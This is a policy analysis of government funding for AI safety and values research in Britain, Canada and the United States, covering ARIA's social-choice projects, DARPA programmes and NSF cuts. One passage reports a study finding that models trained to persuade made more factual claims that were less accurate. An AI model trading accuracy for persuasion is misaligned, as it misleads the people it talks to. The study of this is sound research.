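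A third scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. The institute wanted proposals for work "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Funders seldom state this requirement, known as additionality, so directly. It is of limited use on an application form, because applicants have no reason to admit that their research would go ahead anyway.

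### The institute's study of persuasion

The institute's own staff also study how AI affects people. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute announced that Science had published its work on how conversational AI persuades people. Institute researchers and university colleagues ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers compared participants' opinions after the conversation with those of people who had not encountered the AI's arguments.

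The researchers tested what makes a model persuasive. Tailoring arguments to what the model had learned about each person, a common fear about AI systems, made little difference in these experiments. Additional training that rewarded persuasive replies had a much larger effect, raising persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the model's instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

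The study provides strong evidence about short conversations, which few university teams could have afforded to collect. It suggests that a regulator worried about political persuasion should look at how a company trains and instructs its model, not only at what information the model has about voters. The study doesn't establish how persuasive an AI system should be. The same skill could help people, for example if an AI benefits adviser persuaded a reluctant claimant to apply for money she was due.

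People who agree to a single conversation for an experiment may also react differently from people who talk to the same assistant every day. In a Canadian project, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto plan to test this by surveying a representative sample of voters several times and comparing those who return to the same chatbot with those who talk to it once. They will also separate the effect of familiarity from that of personalised messages, since regular users usually get both.

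### Canada's programme at CIFAR

The government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run an independent research programme for Canada's AI safety institute, according to Davidson (2026), *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. The programme's directors chose to start with current and emerging risks and address the possible threat to human survival later (Lowey (2025), *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The British fund was designed with much more powerful future systems in mind.

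CIFAR committed C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten received one-year "Catalyst" grants of C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other two were research networks, one on AI in the legal system and one on inequality between languages, which received C$700,000 each over two years (University of Waterloo, 2025, *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety*). Work in the first year included safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots and a tool to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation.

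The four projects in the Alignment Project followed in February 2026. In March, CIFAR gave just over C$1 million to eight more projects (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). That brought the total to 24 projects and a little over C$4 million, or about 15% of the C$27 million.

The March awards include some of the most direct research on values that any safety institute has funded. Victoria Lemieux at the University of British Columbia is working with Indigenous partners on a way for communities to govern the AI systems they use. The team draws on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace, the constitution of a confederacy of Indigenous nations, and on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. It plans to try the result in practice.

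Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager at Waterloo and Rohit Lamba at Cornell are studying how a community could decide what a language model should do. Developers often train models on people's rankings of possible answers. A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. The team's techniques will include quadratic voting, in which people receive a budget of credits to spend on several questions. One vote on a question takes one credit, two votes take four, three take nine, and so on.

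Suppose 100 people are deciding whether the benefits adviser should mention payments that nobody asked about. Twenty are claimants, who care a great deal, and 80 are non-claimants, who are mildly opposed. If everyone has one vote, the claimants lose 80 to 20. Under quadratic voting, each non-claimant might spend one credit on one vote against, while each claimant spends 25 credits on five votes in favour. The claimants then win 100 to 80, but each has 25 fewer credits for other questions.

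The method is open to manipulation. One person needs 25 credits to cast five votes, but five people can cast one vote each for a total of five credits. People can therefore gain by trading favours with friends or by inventing voters, which is easy online. The team is looking for rules that limit such coordination. Even with perfect rules, somebody has to decide who gets a vote and whether strong feelings should count for more than mild ones.

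## How much of the money goes to the question of what AI should value?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a group of projects that, like the Canadian one on quadratic voting, study how people should decide what an AI system does. They belong to TA1.4, the sociotechnical part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that mainly funds mathematics and software.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered TA1.4 teams £3.4 million, just under 6% of the programme's budget, to find ways for groups with conflicting aims to agree on what an AI system may do.

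### Why a safety proof needs a decision about values

Under ARIA's original plan, experts would build a mathematical model of a real-world system, such as a power grid. People would write a specification of acceptable behaviour, for instance a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the proposal met the specification, and a separate program would check the proof. ARIA called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper".

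Such a proof can be valid even if the specification is bad, for example if it sets a limit on blackouts that is too loose for a hospital. Much technical alignment research can leave the choice of aims vague, but here somebody has to choose a number, so the programme needed people who study how societies make choices.

The call suggested studying how to help the public deliberate about acceptable risks, how to bargain when people's goals can't be reconciled, how an AI developer should govern itself, and how to share the gains from automation fairly. ARIA was also interested in "societal risk curves", which nuclear and aviation regulators use to show how often they will tolerate accidents of each size. A curve might allow one accident per century that kills ten people, but only one per 100,000 years that kills a thousand.

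ARIA planned to judge projects by whether they shaped the design and use of Safeguarded AI, during the programme and afterwards. It named four kinds of useful output: mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making rules that an organisation could legally adopt, and "crystallised philosophical or strategic insights". Unlike NSF's Fairness in AI programme, ARIA could therefore fund a philosopher to produce an argument, but the argument had to inform decisions about Safeguarded AI.

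The call did not cover research on societal effects. ARIA reserved another £1 million for a second phase on that subject, which it expected to open around late 2026, when there would be a more definite technology to study.

### The six teams

ARIA (2024) planned to support two to six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025, and it chose six. If it spent the full £3.4 million, each team received about £570,000 on average.

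The team list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page includes Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, who works on "law-following AI" and has argued that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on using public deliberation to write specifications. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute want to build a research field around better formal models of society. Their institute has long argued that a list of preferences cannot fully express a person's values.

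Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations is studying how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves, with AI's help. A team from the University of Birmingham and Germany's CISPA research centre is working on ways to verify that an AI system is safe without exposing private information. For example, a regulator might check a company's proof without seeing the model.

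The sixth project, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Markus Brill leads it, and ARIA lists him at the University of Warwick.

### How ASPAI combines different safety limits

Suppose the benefits office wants to let its AI adviser reject some claims without a human check. It is considering a limit of 1%, 3% or 10% on the share of eligible claims that the adviser may wrongly reject. A higher limit makes decisions faster and cheaper. The office consults 100 people in three groups.

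| Group | People | Order of preference | Limits they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term claimants | 40 | 1%, 3%, 10% | 1% and 3% |
| People waiting for a first payment | 25 | 3%, 10%, 1% | 3% and 10% |
| Taxpayers who do not claim | 35 | 10%, 3%, 1% | 3% and 10% |

If the office took the average of everyone's favourite limit, which is 4.65%, the taxpayers would have a reason to exaggerate. If all 35 asked for 50% instead of 10%, the average would rise to 18.65%.

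In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose using the median for numerical thresholds. (Niclas Boehmer is a member of the ASPAI team.) The median is the middle value when all 100 answers are in order. Here it is 3%, and the taxpayers cannot raise it by exaggerating. However, the median gives a minority little protection. If 51 of the 100 were taxpayers, it would be 10%, however much harm the claimants expected from that threshold.

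*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which ASPAI funded, addresses that problem. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they accept. The paper's rules then remove the options that society should not consent to and leave the choice among the rest to a later decision.

The researchers give three reasons for removing an option, one of which is that too few people accept it. If the office requires a majority, the 1% limit fails because only the 40 claimants accept it. The 10% limit passes with 60.

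Another reason is that an option is too harmful to a minority. Under the researchers' rule, a group can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all rank it low enough. The smaller the group, the lower its members must rank the option. If the group is a fraction *s* of the population, its members must all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s* of the available options to that one.

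The claimants are 40% of the population, so to block the 10% limit, they must all prefer more than 60% of the options to it. They prefer two of the three, or 67%, so they can block it. If they were only 30% of the population, they would need to prefer more than 70% and could not block it.

The third reason for removing an option is that a clearly better one exists. In this example, everyone accepts the 3% limit, so a limit that some people reject would be hard to defend, and only 3% is left.

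Blocking power grows in proportion to a group's size because, as the French economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1981, groups with any more power could jointly block every option. But his original rule did not depend on which options people accept. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which nearly everyone accepts nearly every option, yet the rule selects only an option that nobody accepts. Their version prevents people from helping to block an option they accept.

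They also recommend a variant that makes a minority's blocking power depend on how many people accept the option. Combined with a test for clearly better alternatives, it meets all three principles. The researchers tried various rules on five datasets covering political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas. On every dataset, rules that could violate a principle in theory also did so in practice. The tests do not show whether people would regard the results as fair.

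Whoever writes the list of options can change the result under the basic blocking rule, because a group's power depends on the share of options it prefers. This weakness would matter in a government office. Suppose the office adds limits of 12% and 15%. The claimants now prefer only two of the five options (40%) to the 10% limit, so they can no longer block it. They can still block 15%, but nobody seriously wanted that limit. In this case the 3% limit is clearly better than 10% and would still rule it out, but many real disputes have no option that everybody accepts.

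### When no single option will do

In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) look for a mixture of options that everyone can accept. For example, an operator might send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more reliable one. This mixture could satisfy people who would reject either model alone. Paul Goldberg is another ASPAI member, and the three researchers thank ARIA.

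In one of their examples, three people score three options from 0 to 1, and each has a minimum average score for a mixture:

| Person | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum | Score for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Person 2 rejects A, person 3 rejects B and person 1 rejects C. But all three accept a mixture of 25% A, 60% B and 15% C. For person 1, the score is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64.

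People seldom know their own scores so precisely, so the algorithm by Choo and colleagues proposes a mixture and asks each person only whether they would accept it. If someone objects, the algorithm asks that person more questions to find their limit, then proposes a new mixture that respects it. It continues until everyone agrees or it has proved that no mixture would satisfy everyone. If no mixture would, the designers know that more negotiation over the existing options won't help and that they need to make the system safer or add new options.

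This approach suits a power grid better than a benefits office, because engineers can average a grid's risks over many hours of operation, while a claimant whose case goes to the worse model gets only that model's decision. Requiring unanimity also rewards people who overstate the minimum they would accept, since anyone can stop a deployment by rejecting every proposal.

None of the three papers reports a trial in which the people affected by a working AI system set its limits. ASPAI's results are definitions, theorems, algorithms and tests on data. They make the choice between voting rules much clearer, but the office must still decide whom to consult and which limits to put on the list. Bachmann and colleagues think these decisions should also be made democratically, for instance through a citizens' council with expert advisers.

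### After Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA cancelled part of the programme while the six teams were at work. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper, but dropped this plan in November 2025 because AI companies' models were improving faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said that many of the abilities this work was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway.

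The agency moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools and later made cybersecurity the main application. The six teams kept their money, because the agency promised on the programme's home page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that contracts, funding and objectives would not change for the part of the programme that includes TA1.4.

However, they lost some of the intended users of their work. In its call, ARIA had suggested that the cancelled machine-learning project could use the teams' mathematical theories to train its systems, and that the new non-profit could write their decision-making rules into its bylaws. The non-profit was the obvious first user for research on how an AI developer should govern itself. Other developers could adopt the same rules, but ARIA does not control those developers.

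Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She keeps TA1.4, remains interested in combining preferences, and wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". She also puts more emphasis on practical questions, such as how a regulator can trust a proof that another organisation produced.

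The move to cybersecurity probably makes the normative work less urgent, because people rarely disagree about whether a firewall should keep intruders out, as they often do about which neighbourhood should lose power first. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, more than six times the TA1.4 budget.

The second phase, on societal effects, had not opened by 3 December 2026, when ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed only a cybersecurity call. ARIA has announced that it cancelled other parts of the programme but has not said that it dropped this one. Ammann does not mention the second phase and describes the part of the programme it belonged to as "fully funded". The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so a project that started now would have about a year to study the effects of a technology that few people have used.

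### US military research on machine values

The US defence research agency, DARPA, has approached machine values through decisions that have no agreed right answer. It announced a programme on such decisions, In the Moment, in 2022. The main example is triage after a battle or disaster, when medics have to choose whom to treat first and experienced medics may disagree.

DARPA is trying to make an algorithm decide as a trusted person would. Researchers identify traits that explain why medics make different choices, such as their willingness to take risks or the weight they give to a patient's responsibility for what happened. They measure those traits by asking people to respond to invented emergencies, then adjust an algorithm to match a particular person's profile. To test the result, they show medics decisions made by people and by algorithms, without saying which is which, and ask which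 decision-makers they would trust to decide for them.

Matching the machine to a trusted person avoids the need for a correct answer and gives researchers something to measure. But it replaces the question of what the machine should value with the question of whom it should copy. A benefits office that matched its AI adviser to an experienced caseworker would have to choose between a strict one and a generous one, and claimants might not trust the person the office trusts. In triage, patients have no say in whose judgement the machine follows.

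ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a later DARPA programme, deals with autonomous weapons and other military systems. Its contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, are developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous system handles it. They simulate missions and vary the details, for example by moving a vehicle from an empty road to one near a school, then adding the possibility that it is carrying a wounded civilian.

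The contractors work from the US military's existing principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA is not asking them to decide whether those principles are the right ones, or whether a machine should ever choose to kill. It also planned for a group of advisers on ethical, legal and social implications.

A measure of difficulty might warn commanders not to use a system in situations it handles badly. But it also involves moral judgements, because researchers have to decide which facts matter, and how much, to score the school mission as harder than the one on the empty road. A commander may take a low score as permission to use the system, even though it only means that the situation resembles ones the researchers considered easy.

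### Sorting the awards

Programme budgets give only a rough idea of how much money goes to normative research, so the table below uses individual awards. It sorts five groups of awards into normative, societal-effects and technical research, by the question each project's main result would answer. Technical research here includes any project that would help a system meet requirements somebody has already chosen, so it covers cybersecurity as well as alignment.

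| Group of awards | Total | Normative | Other awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, TA1.4 | 6 | 5 | 1 technical |
| ARIA, cybersecurity | 8 | 0 | 8 technical |
| NSF and Amazon, Fairness in AI, third round | 13 | 1 | Mostly technical, a few on societal effects |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first 11 projects | 11 | 0 | 11 technical |
| Responsible AI UK, keystone projects | 3 | 0 | 1 on societal effects, 1 technical, 1 mixed |

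Six of the 41 awards are normative, and five of those come from TA1.4. The only normative award among the 35 outside TA1.4 is the Harvard project on what fairness should mean, which received about 9% of the money that Amazon Science lists for its round.

The classification of several projects is doubtful. O'Keefe's project takes its values from existing law, so it could count as a technical project with a legal specification. It is in the normative column because the claim that an AI agent should put the law above its user's orders is normative. Petropoulos studies how organisations make decisions, which counts as normative only because normative research includes the question of who should decide. A stricter rule would exclude both and reduce TA1.4's total to three. The title of Edelman and Lowe's project would also fit a purely descriptive study of society.

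The mixed project is PHAWM, on audits by ordinary people. Counting it as normative would raise the total to seven.

These groups are not a representative sample, so the table cannot give a percentage for all government spending. It does show that normative projects appear mainly where a funder has asked for them. ARIA designed TA1.4 for normative research, while its cybersecurity call and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were technical from the start.

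The first round of the Alignment Project was about eight times as large as the TA1.4 budget, but the AI Security Institute did not directly ask for normative projects. A few of the funded projects, such as one on how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences, come close to normative questions.

A rough upper limit for Britain is about 3% of what UKRI plans to spend on AI each year. RAi UK and BRAID account for about 2.4%, and the rest is TA1.4, which cost about £2.3 million a year if ARIA spent the full amount over 18 months. That estimate is far too high because much of RAi UK's work is not normative. TA1.4 and BRAID alone come to just over 1%. Neither estimate includes grants from open competitions.

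### Why the share is small

Normative research receives a small share of the money partly because it is cheap. An average TA1.4 team received about £570,000, while the average for ARIA's cybersecurity projects is £2.75 million. Philosophers don't need computing clusters or teams of security testers. If governments funded equal numbers of researchers in both fields, the normative share of the money would still be well below half. Lower costs don't fully explain a share as small as 1%, but a funder could support several times as much normative research without much effect on its AI budget.

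Funders' rules about disciplines also affect which research gets money. NSF wanted every fairness project to have a leader with computing expertise, and ARIA addressed its TA1.4 call to the "economic, social, legal and political sciences". Much of the normative work that has won money from AI programmes uses mathematics from economics. ASPAI studies voting rules, the Harvard team measures welfare, and the Canadian team at Waterloo and Cornell uses quadratic voting. A computer scientist on a review panel can check a theorem about voting but may find it harder to judge an essay on whether claimants deserve a larger say because they bear the consequences of errors. The exact definitions in mathematical work are an advantage because anyone can find where they fail, as the weakness in the blocking rule shows. But a panel that trusts only mathematical work will leave out much of political philosophy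 and law.

Funders also want results that somebody can use, and a researcher can promise an algorithm in 18 months more easily than a better understanding of fairness. TA1.4 teams had to agree success criteria with ARIA before they started and report every quarter, and ARIA could stop a project that missed its criteria. The European Commission's scoring of cluster proposals also favours usable results.

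It is even harder to promise a useful result if the answer may be that nobody should build the system. Bachmann and colleagues put the question of whether to build it at the start of AI development, before the choice of data or training goals. In most of the calls described so far, funders assume that somebody will build the system and invite researchers to make it fairer, safer or easier to govern.

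Finally, officials tend to fund research that starts from values the state has already adopted. DARPA uses the military's own principles, projects in the EU's clusters refer to the AI Act, and Karen Yeung's team in Birmingham worked from equality law. Officials may not have planned this, but it protects them, because a minister can defend a project that applies an existing law much more easily than one that tells citizens what a good life is.

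A respectable argument for such caution is that a government whose citizens disagree about morality should hesitate to pay for an official answer to what AI should value. Gabriel thinks researchers should look for fair ways to choose AI's values. A government can support that work without endorsing any particular values, and ARIA largely took this approach by funding research on deliberation and voting.

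But no process is completely neutral. In the benefits example, the result depended on the size of each group, the options on the list and the share of people needed to block an option. Somebody has to defend those choices on moral grounds, which the theorems do not provide. That work would need philosophers and lawyers as well as mathematicians, and it would cost very little by the standards of AI research.

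## What happens to this research when a government's priorities change?

Research on AI's values and effects receives a small share of public money, which a government can withdraw quickly. The clearest example is the United States, where the Trump administration has, since early 2025, cancelled research grants, begun to close the National Science Foundation's social science directorate (SBE) and set its own rules for the values of the AI it buys. Congress has refused some of the deepest cuts, with mixed success.

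### The grant terminations of spring 2025

On 18 April 2025 NSF began telling grant holders that it was ending awards "not aligned with agency priorities", as Seger reported in *NSF Continues Grant Terminations; Director Resigns* (2025). NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned six days later.

Two of NSF's new priorities affected research on AI. NSF would no longer support projects whose benefits it considered limited to particular groups, such as one race or sex. A study of whether an algorithm treats Black defendants worse might conflict with this rule. NSF also ruled out research meant to combat misinformation if the results could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech, which might exclude a study of deepfakes in elections.

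NSF terminated grants under a clause in its standard grant conditions, according to the University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*. The terminations took effect immediately. Universities could claim costs up to that day and had 30 days to account for them.

Two counts show where the cuts fell. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* summarises NSF's own list. (COSSA, the Consortium of Social Science Associations, lobbies for the social sciences.) Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* comes from a crowdsourced database of cancelled grants. The summary is undated, but its total is close to the number of grants terminated before 2 May, when NSF ended more than 330 others. All but two of the grants ended that day were in education, according to The Hechinger Report.

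| Directorate | Grant Witness, probably late April 2025 | NSF's list, 21 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| STEM Education | 417 grants, $323 million | 839 grants, $888 million |
| SBE | 266 grants, $78 million | 320 grants, $91 million |
| Computer science | 85 grants, $45 million | No figure in COSSA's summary |
| All directorates | 1,043 grants, $616 million | 1,752 grants, $1.4 billion |

Science education lost most of the money from cancelled grants. The social, behavioral and economic sciences (SBE) lost the second-largest number of grants but only about 7% of the money, because their grants averaged about $284,000, compared with more than $1 million in education. These totals do not show how many of the cancelled grants dealt with AI bias or ethics.

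The evidence on misinformation research is better. Zachary Terrell worked at NSF for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting operation. On 19 May 2025 he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate (Alder, *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*, 2026). Other messages suggest that he used a list from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants in programmes that Congress had required. The White House list is blacked out in the released copy, so outsiders cannot tell which projects were on it or how many involved AI.

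In July 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds. The White House denies that this contradicts the cancellation of existing grants. A spokesperson told Alder that Kratsios was speaking for his own office, and that DOGE had given agencies guidance on "retrospective, one-time grants" in line with the president's order against DEI programmes. The distinction between choosing proposals and cancelling grants makes little difference, because cancelling a grant also affects which proposals NSF funds.

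Some researchers regained their grants through appeals, court orders or their universities' settlements with the government. On 29 August 2025, Grant Witness listed 1,552 NSF grants as cancelled and another 417 as "possibly reinstated", about a fifth of the combined total, according to Physics Today. A researcher's chances of regaining a grant depended partly on her employer. An injunction helped University of California researchers, and a judge later ruled the termination of Harvard's grants illegal, Scientific American reports.

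According to Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, the grants still terminated as of June 2026 had $762 million unspent when NSF first disrupted them. NSF had also resumed terminating grants, with 19 new terminations in April and May. Outside counts are now probably too low. According to Grant Witness (2026), NSF had not updated its public list since June 2025, and indefinite suspensions, such as those at Berkeley, do not appear in public grant records.

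### The August 2025 order on grants

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking. It required each agency to designate a senior political appointee to oversee the review of new funding calls and awards. These appointees must use their own judgement and may not routinely defer to expert reviewers, whose recommendations are only advisory. Awards must, where applicable, advance the president's policy priorities. Trump's stated reasons for the order included a complaint that NSF had spent millions on AI tools for censoring social media.

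Expert reviewers only advised the NSF officials who made funding decisions, but most of those officials were scientists. Under the order, a proposal to test hiring software for racial bias could receive excellent reviews and the support of NSF's own specialists, and still be rejected because an appointee disliked the subject.

The order also directed the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make grants easier to end. In May 2026 OMB proposed rules that would let agencies terminate active grants whenever their priorities changed and give political appointees the power to approve awards. NSF planned to change its own rules to match but had dropped the plan by mid-November, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026) in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. A legal block on OMB's proposal depends on the government's stopgap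 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

### The closing of SBE

In its 2026 budget request, the administration asked Congress to cut SBE's funding. Congress refused and directed NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, according to a statement quoted by Eos.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began to close its Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE). On 3 April 2026 the administration published a 2027 budget request that would cut NSF's funding by 54% and give SBE nothing. That same day, NSF's leaders reportedly told staff that they would start dissolving the directorate in advance, according to the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026). Eos later reported that the administration removed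 the entire National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, that month.

Some of SBE's work would continue elsewhere. Under the request, NSF would transfer staff and any continuing grants "that align with Administration priorities, such as in behavioral and cognitive science", as quoted in Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President’s Budget Request*. That might include a psychologist's research on how people learn from chatbots, but is less likely to include a sociologist's research on how welfare offices use them.

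In August 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities, with calls for basic research across its science directorates except SBE. A spokesperson said that SBE "has not been shut down" and that NSF was planning prudently to carry out the president's agenda (McMurray, 2026, *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*). A former SBE programme director told McMurray that NSF had frozen hiring and was not replacing programme directors whose terms ended. Even if SBE received money, it would not have enough staff to write a call quickly or handle the applications.

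Eight days after announcing those calls, NSF also narrowed its main graduate fellowship. It left SBE off the list of participating directorates and removed political science, public policy, science policy, and law and social science from the eligible fields, according to COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026). These fields train many of the people who could study what AI does to courts and elections. A later government could restore a budget in a year, but replacing a missing group of doctoral students takes much longer.

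On 9 November 2026, researchers and scientific societies sued NSF over the closure of its social science unit. They called the closure a unilateral decision that violated the Administrative Procedure Act, as Spitalniak reported in *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* (2026) for Higher Ed Dive. The act lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers.

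The plaintiffs are three societies, led by the Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, and two researchers in Massachusetts. Their complaint, quoted in *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (Corbett, 2026), alleges that NSF acted without a director and without consulting its board. It also alleges that NSF has released the academics on loan to SBE from universities and reassigned nearly all of SBE's permanent staff. If so, SBE still legally existed in August but had few staff left.

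### The arguments over SBE

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* gives two reasons for the agency's choices, which are that money is short and that it wants to end "woke and weaponized grant programs" that paid for "radical DEI projects" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Stepman (2026), a supporter of the changes, goes further in *Gravy Train Ends*, published by the conservative Daily Signal, and argues that the administration is unwinding policies that were in many cases illegal. The National Association of Scholars, which campaigns for merit and intellectual freedom in universities, asked to join a lawsuit to defend NSF's new priorities, according to its lawyers at HLLI.

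These are reasons to end particular programmes. A government can fairly object to a grant that reserves benefits for members of one race. But these reasons do much less to justify closing a directorate that also funds economics, linguistics and long-running surveys of American voters. A shortage of money might explain cutting the directorate's budget in line with the rest of NSF's, but not eliminating it.

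Critics emphasise how much depends on SBE, which provides 63% of federal funding for academic research in the social and psychological sciences, according to APSA. CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for NSF's budget, argues that SBE's research plays a central role in developing AI. That claim is hard to prove, given that SBE accounted for only about 2% of NSF's spending on AI. Most of these critics also represent people who receive the grants. The former programme director who spoke to McMurray said that if NSF scatters SBE's subjects among other directorates, an application is less likely to reach a reviewer who understands it.

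Congress has not taken one clear position for 2027. The House committee's bill and report do not mention the plan to eliminate SBE, according to the American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*. Yet COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) notes that the same report encourages NSF to support research on AI's implications for society. SBE is the directorate best equipped to fund that research, but the committee has not defended it.

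In November the Senate's draft bills gave science agencies flat funding or modest increases instead of the administration's steep cuts. Neither chamber's version had become law by 1 December, and the stopgap budget was due to expire on 11 December. COSSA expected another stopgap, according to its *Issue 23 (December 1)* (2026). The Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may rewrite the bills, according to COSSA's *Issue 22 (November 17)* (2026).

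NSF's acting head leaves at the end of 2026, and a Senate committee has cancelled its vote on the president's nominee, Jim O'Neill, according to AIP. NSF may then have no confirmed director to carry out whatever Congress decides.

### The order on "woke AI"

While the administration was cutting research on AI's values, it also took its own position on what those values should be. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy. Companies remain free to sell other models to private customers.

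The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and not slant its answers towards dogmas "such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show what judgements it has built in by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks the rules, the company may have to pay for the model's removal.

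Few people would object to the first principle. The second is harder to apply, and the only example of a dogma that the order names comes from one side of American politics. Suppose a claimant asks an AI benefits adviser whether the office refuses more claims from Black applicants, and the data show that it does. Truth-seeking requires the adviser to report the gap. The adviser could then stop, or it could list possible causes, including discrimination, and people who disagree about discrimination will also disagree about which answer is neutral.

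Officials chose these two principles by decree. A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and somebody has to choose the values of a public adviser, but agencies need research to apply the principles. To test a model for political slant, for example, they need to know which questions to ask it and how Americans of different views judge the answers. Political scientists and psychologists have long experience with such problems, and SBE has been their main source of federal money for basic research.

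### New names and narrower remits

Governments can also drop a subject without cancelling a grant. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

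Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. He was partly right, since it had studied dangerous capabilities from the start, and ten months later it announced its large study of political persuasion. The change is easier to see in its grants. Before it was renamed, the institute had invited proposals on AI in courts, workplaces and other parts of society, while its later Alignment Project was about AI systems that endanger collective security.

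The US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre was to test models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST, the centre's parent body, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

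Opposition to DEI cannot fully explain the shift from bias to security, because Britain made it under a Labour government and the United States under a Republican one. Few people in any party oppose work on security, while a finding of bias usually offends somebody. Neither government needed a legislative vote to make the change.

### How much control should voters have?

Taxpayers fund this research and can reasonably expect elections to affect what they pay for. The argument is especially strong for normative research, because a conclusion about whose interests an AI system should serve is partly a political claim. Many voters, for example, reject defining fairness as equal results between groups, and the officials who decided in 2019 that fairness deserved its own NSF programme were not elected. Governments have always steered public funding to some extent, and a rule that they may never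 change which subjects are funded would protect whatever was fashionable when the rule began.

In the American case, however, voters had elected both the Congress that voted to protect SBE and the president whose appointees began to close it. An appeal to democracy therefore does not show why the president's view should prevail, particularly on spending, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

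Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they fund research on AI while using AI to police, assess benefits and decide who may enter the country. A government that can stop any grant can stop research likely to embarrass it and fund more convenient questions instead. *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the administration has been supporting research on alleged vaccine injuries, harms from 5G networks and supposed links between gender dysphoria and violence. People who welcomed its decision to stop misinformation research might object to how a government they dislike would use the same power.

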